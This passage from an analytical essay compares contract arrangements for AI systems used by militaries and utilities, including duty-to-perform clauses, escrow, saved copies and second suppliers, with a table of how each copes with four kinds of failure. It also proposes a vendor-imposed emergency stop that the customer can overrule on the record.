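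Trope uses Google's work on Project Maven, which applied machine learning to drone footage, to show how the clause might work. More than 3,000 employees asked the company to cancel the project, and Google refused. The contract is not public, but if it followed the standard rules, Google could not have stopped work even if it had found a breach by the Pentagon. The Pentagon also records each contractor's performance and uses the record when it awards later contracts, which gives companies another reason to continue. Google eventually left by not seeking further Maven contracts, and it later won other defence work.

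The clause gives the customer time, but only until the contract ends. It obliges the vendor to deliver only what it has already promised, so the vendor does not have to supply a new version unless it promised one. Until a court or board decides the dispute, the vendor may have to keep supporting a use that it considers unsafe, which can be a heavy burden.

The clause does not apply automatically to "other transaction" agreements like Anthropic's 2025 prototype deal. It binds the prime contractor, so a model company that supplies an integrator has the same duty only if their subcontract includes it. Private utilities and foreign armies also have to negotiate their own version. A utility could ask its alarm vendor to continue service for 90 days during any dispute, as long as the utility keeps paying.

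### How the arrangements cope with four failures

The table shows how each arrangement would work if a repair arrives late, an update is faulty, the supplier refuses to continue or the customer makes a harmful change.

| Arrangement | Late repair | Faulty update | Supplier's refusal | Harmful change by the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint approval | Can delay it further | Strong, if the customer runs different tests | No help, because the vendor can withhold its signature | Strong, but only if the vendor must also approve the customer's changes |
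| Saved copy | No help if the old version has the same flaw | Strong, once someone notices the fault | Keeps the system running for a fixed time | Can undo the change, once someone notices it |
| Escrow | Helps only a customer that can write its own repair | Little help, because release takes too long | Helps after release, with staff, hardware and tests | No help; gives the customer more that it can change |
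| Watched connection | Speeds diagnosis, unless the operator has cut the link | Can block delivery but cannot repair the damage | No help | Helps only if the vendor may see the logs |
| Second supplier | Helps if the other product lacks the flaw | Strong, if the switch is quick | Strong | No help; the customer may choose a product with weaker safeguards |
| Duty to perform | Keeps work going but does not make it faster | Little help | Strong until the contract ends | No help; may oblige the vendor to keep supporting the system |

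None of the six arrangements reliably deals with a repair that arrives late. At Dhahran, joint approval would have slowed the correction to the Patriot software, and a saved copy of the software would have contained the same clock error. The crews there mainly lacked a precise warning, so a contract should also include a duty to warn, as CISA recommends.

Some of these arrangements cover each other's weaknesses. For example, a saved copy keeps the alarm tool running while an escrow agent decides whether to release the weights, or while the utility moves to its second supplier. Others conflict, because if every change needs the vendor's signature, a vendor that stops supporting the system also stops the customer from repairing it. The vendor's veto should therefore end when its support ends.

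### An emergency stop that the customer can overrule

The options in the table are weakest in the last column, where only joint approval can prevent a harmful change by the customer. A vendor that discovers a danger after a system has entered service needs another way to act. The contract could let the vendor recommend a stop, or impose one that the customer can overrule on the record.

The vendor can recommend a stop by telling the customer which function is dangerous, what the evidence is and what to use instead, and the customer then decides whether to stop. If the vendor imposes a stop, the system switches to its fallback after a short countdown unless a named person on duty keeps it running. In both cases, if the customer overrules the vendor, it records who made the decision, when and why, and the two sides review it within a few days.

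Suppose the alarm vendor learns at 2 a.m. that its latest version hides overloads on one type of line. The vendor imposes a stop with a 15-minute countdown. A storm is producing thousands of alarms, and the supervisor does not think the staff can manage with the raw list. She keeps the tool running, has two people watch the affected lines directly and logs her reasons.

The argument for this power is that the vendor has a wider view and may see a problem that a tired supervisor misses because the tool appears to work. A countdown also protects the public when nobody at the customer answers the phone. The record discourages managers from ignoring a serious warning to save money, and it gives investigators a starting point after an accident. The Pentagon objected to having to call Anthropic for permission, but under this arrangement the vendor must contact the customer, and the officer makes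 the final decision.

The first objection to letting the vendor stop a deployed system is that it requires a kill switch, which attackers or governments could misuse. The customer's right to overrule a stop limits the damage, but it doesn't help when a drone operator has less than a minute to respond. If the system runs on an isolated network, the vendor can only recommend a stop.

The vendor may also send too many warnings, since they are easy to issue and may protect it from blame. Supervisors might then overrule them out of habit, or obey every one because nobody gets into trouble for following the vendor's advice. The vendor should therefore have to record its evidence too, and the review should count its false alarms. If a military customer needs to keep its reasons secret, an inspector with the right clearance could hold the record.

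The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), an executive order of August 26, lets the US energy secretary order grid operators to isolate or disconnect certain foreign equipment they have already installed. The secretary must first consider the effects on reliability and safety, whether secure replacements are available and whether essential services can continue, and may let operators comply in phases. An AI vendor usually cannot judge any of these factors for a particular control room, which is a strong argument for letting the customer overrule the vendor.

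Because the customer can overrule a stop, the vendor's power to stop the system is unsuitable for dealing with a customer that deliberately breaks the rules. If the contract limits that power to technical defects and stolen access, the vendor has to handle disputes over forbidden uses through its ordinary right to end the service. The vendor can recommend a stop without special access, however the system is delivered. Imposing a stop is easiest to justify when the system is connected and only gives advice, and staff at the site have recently practised working without it.
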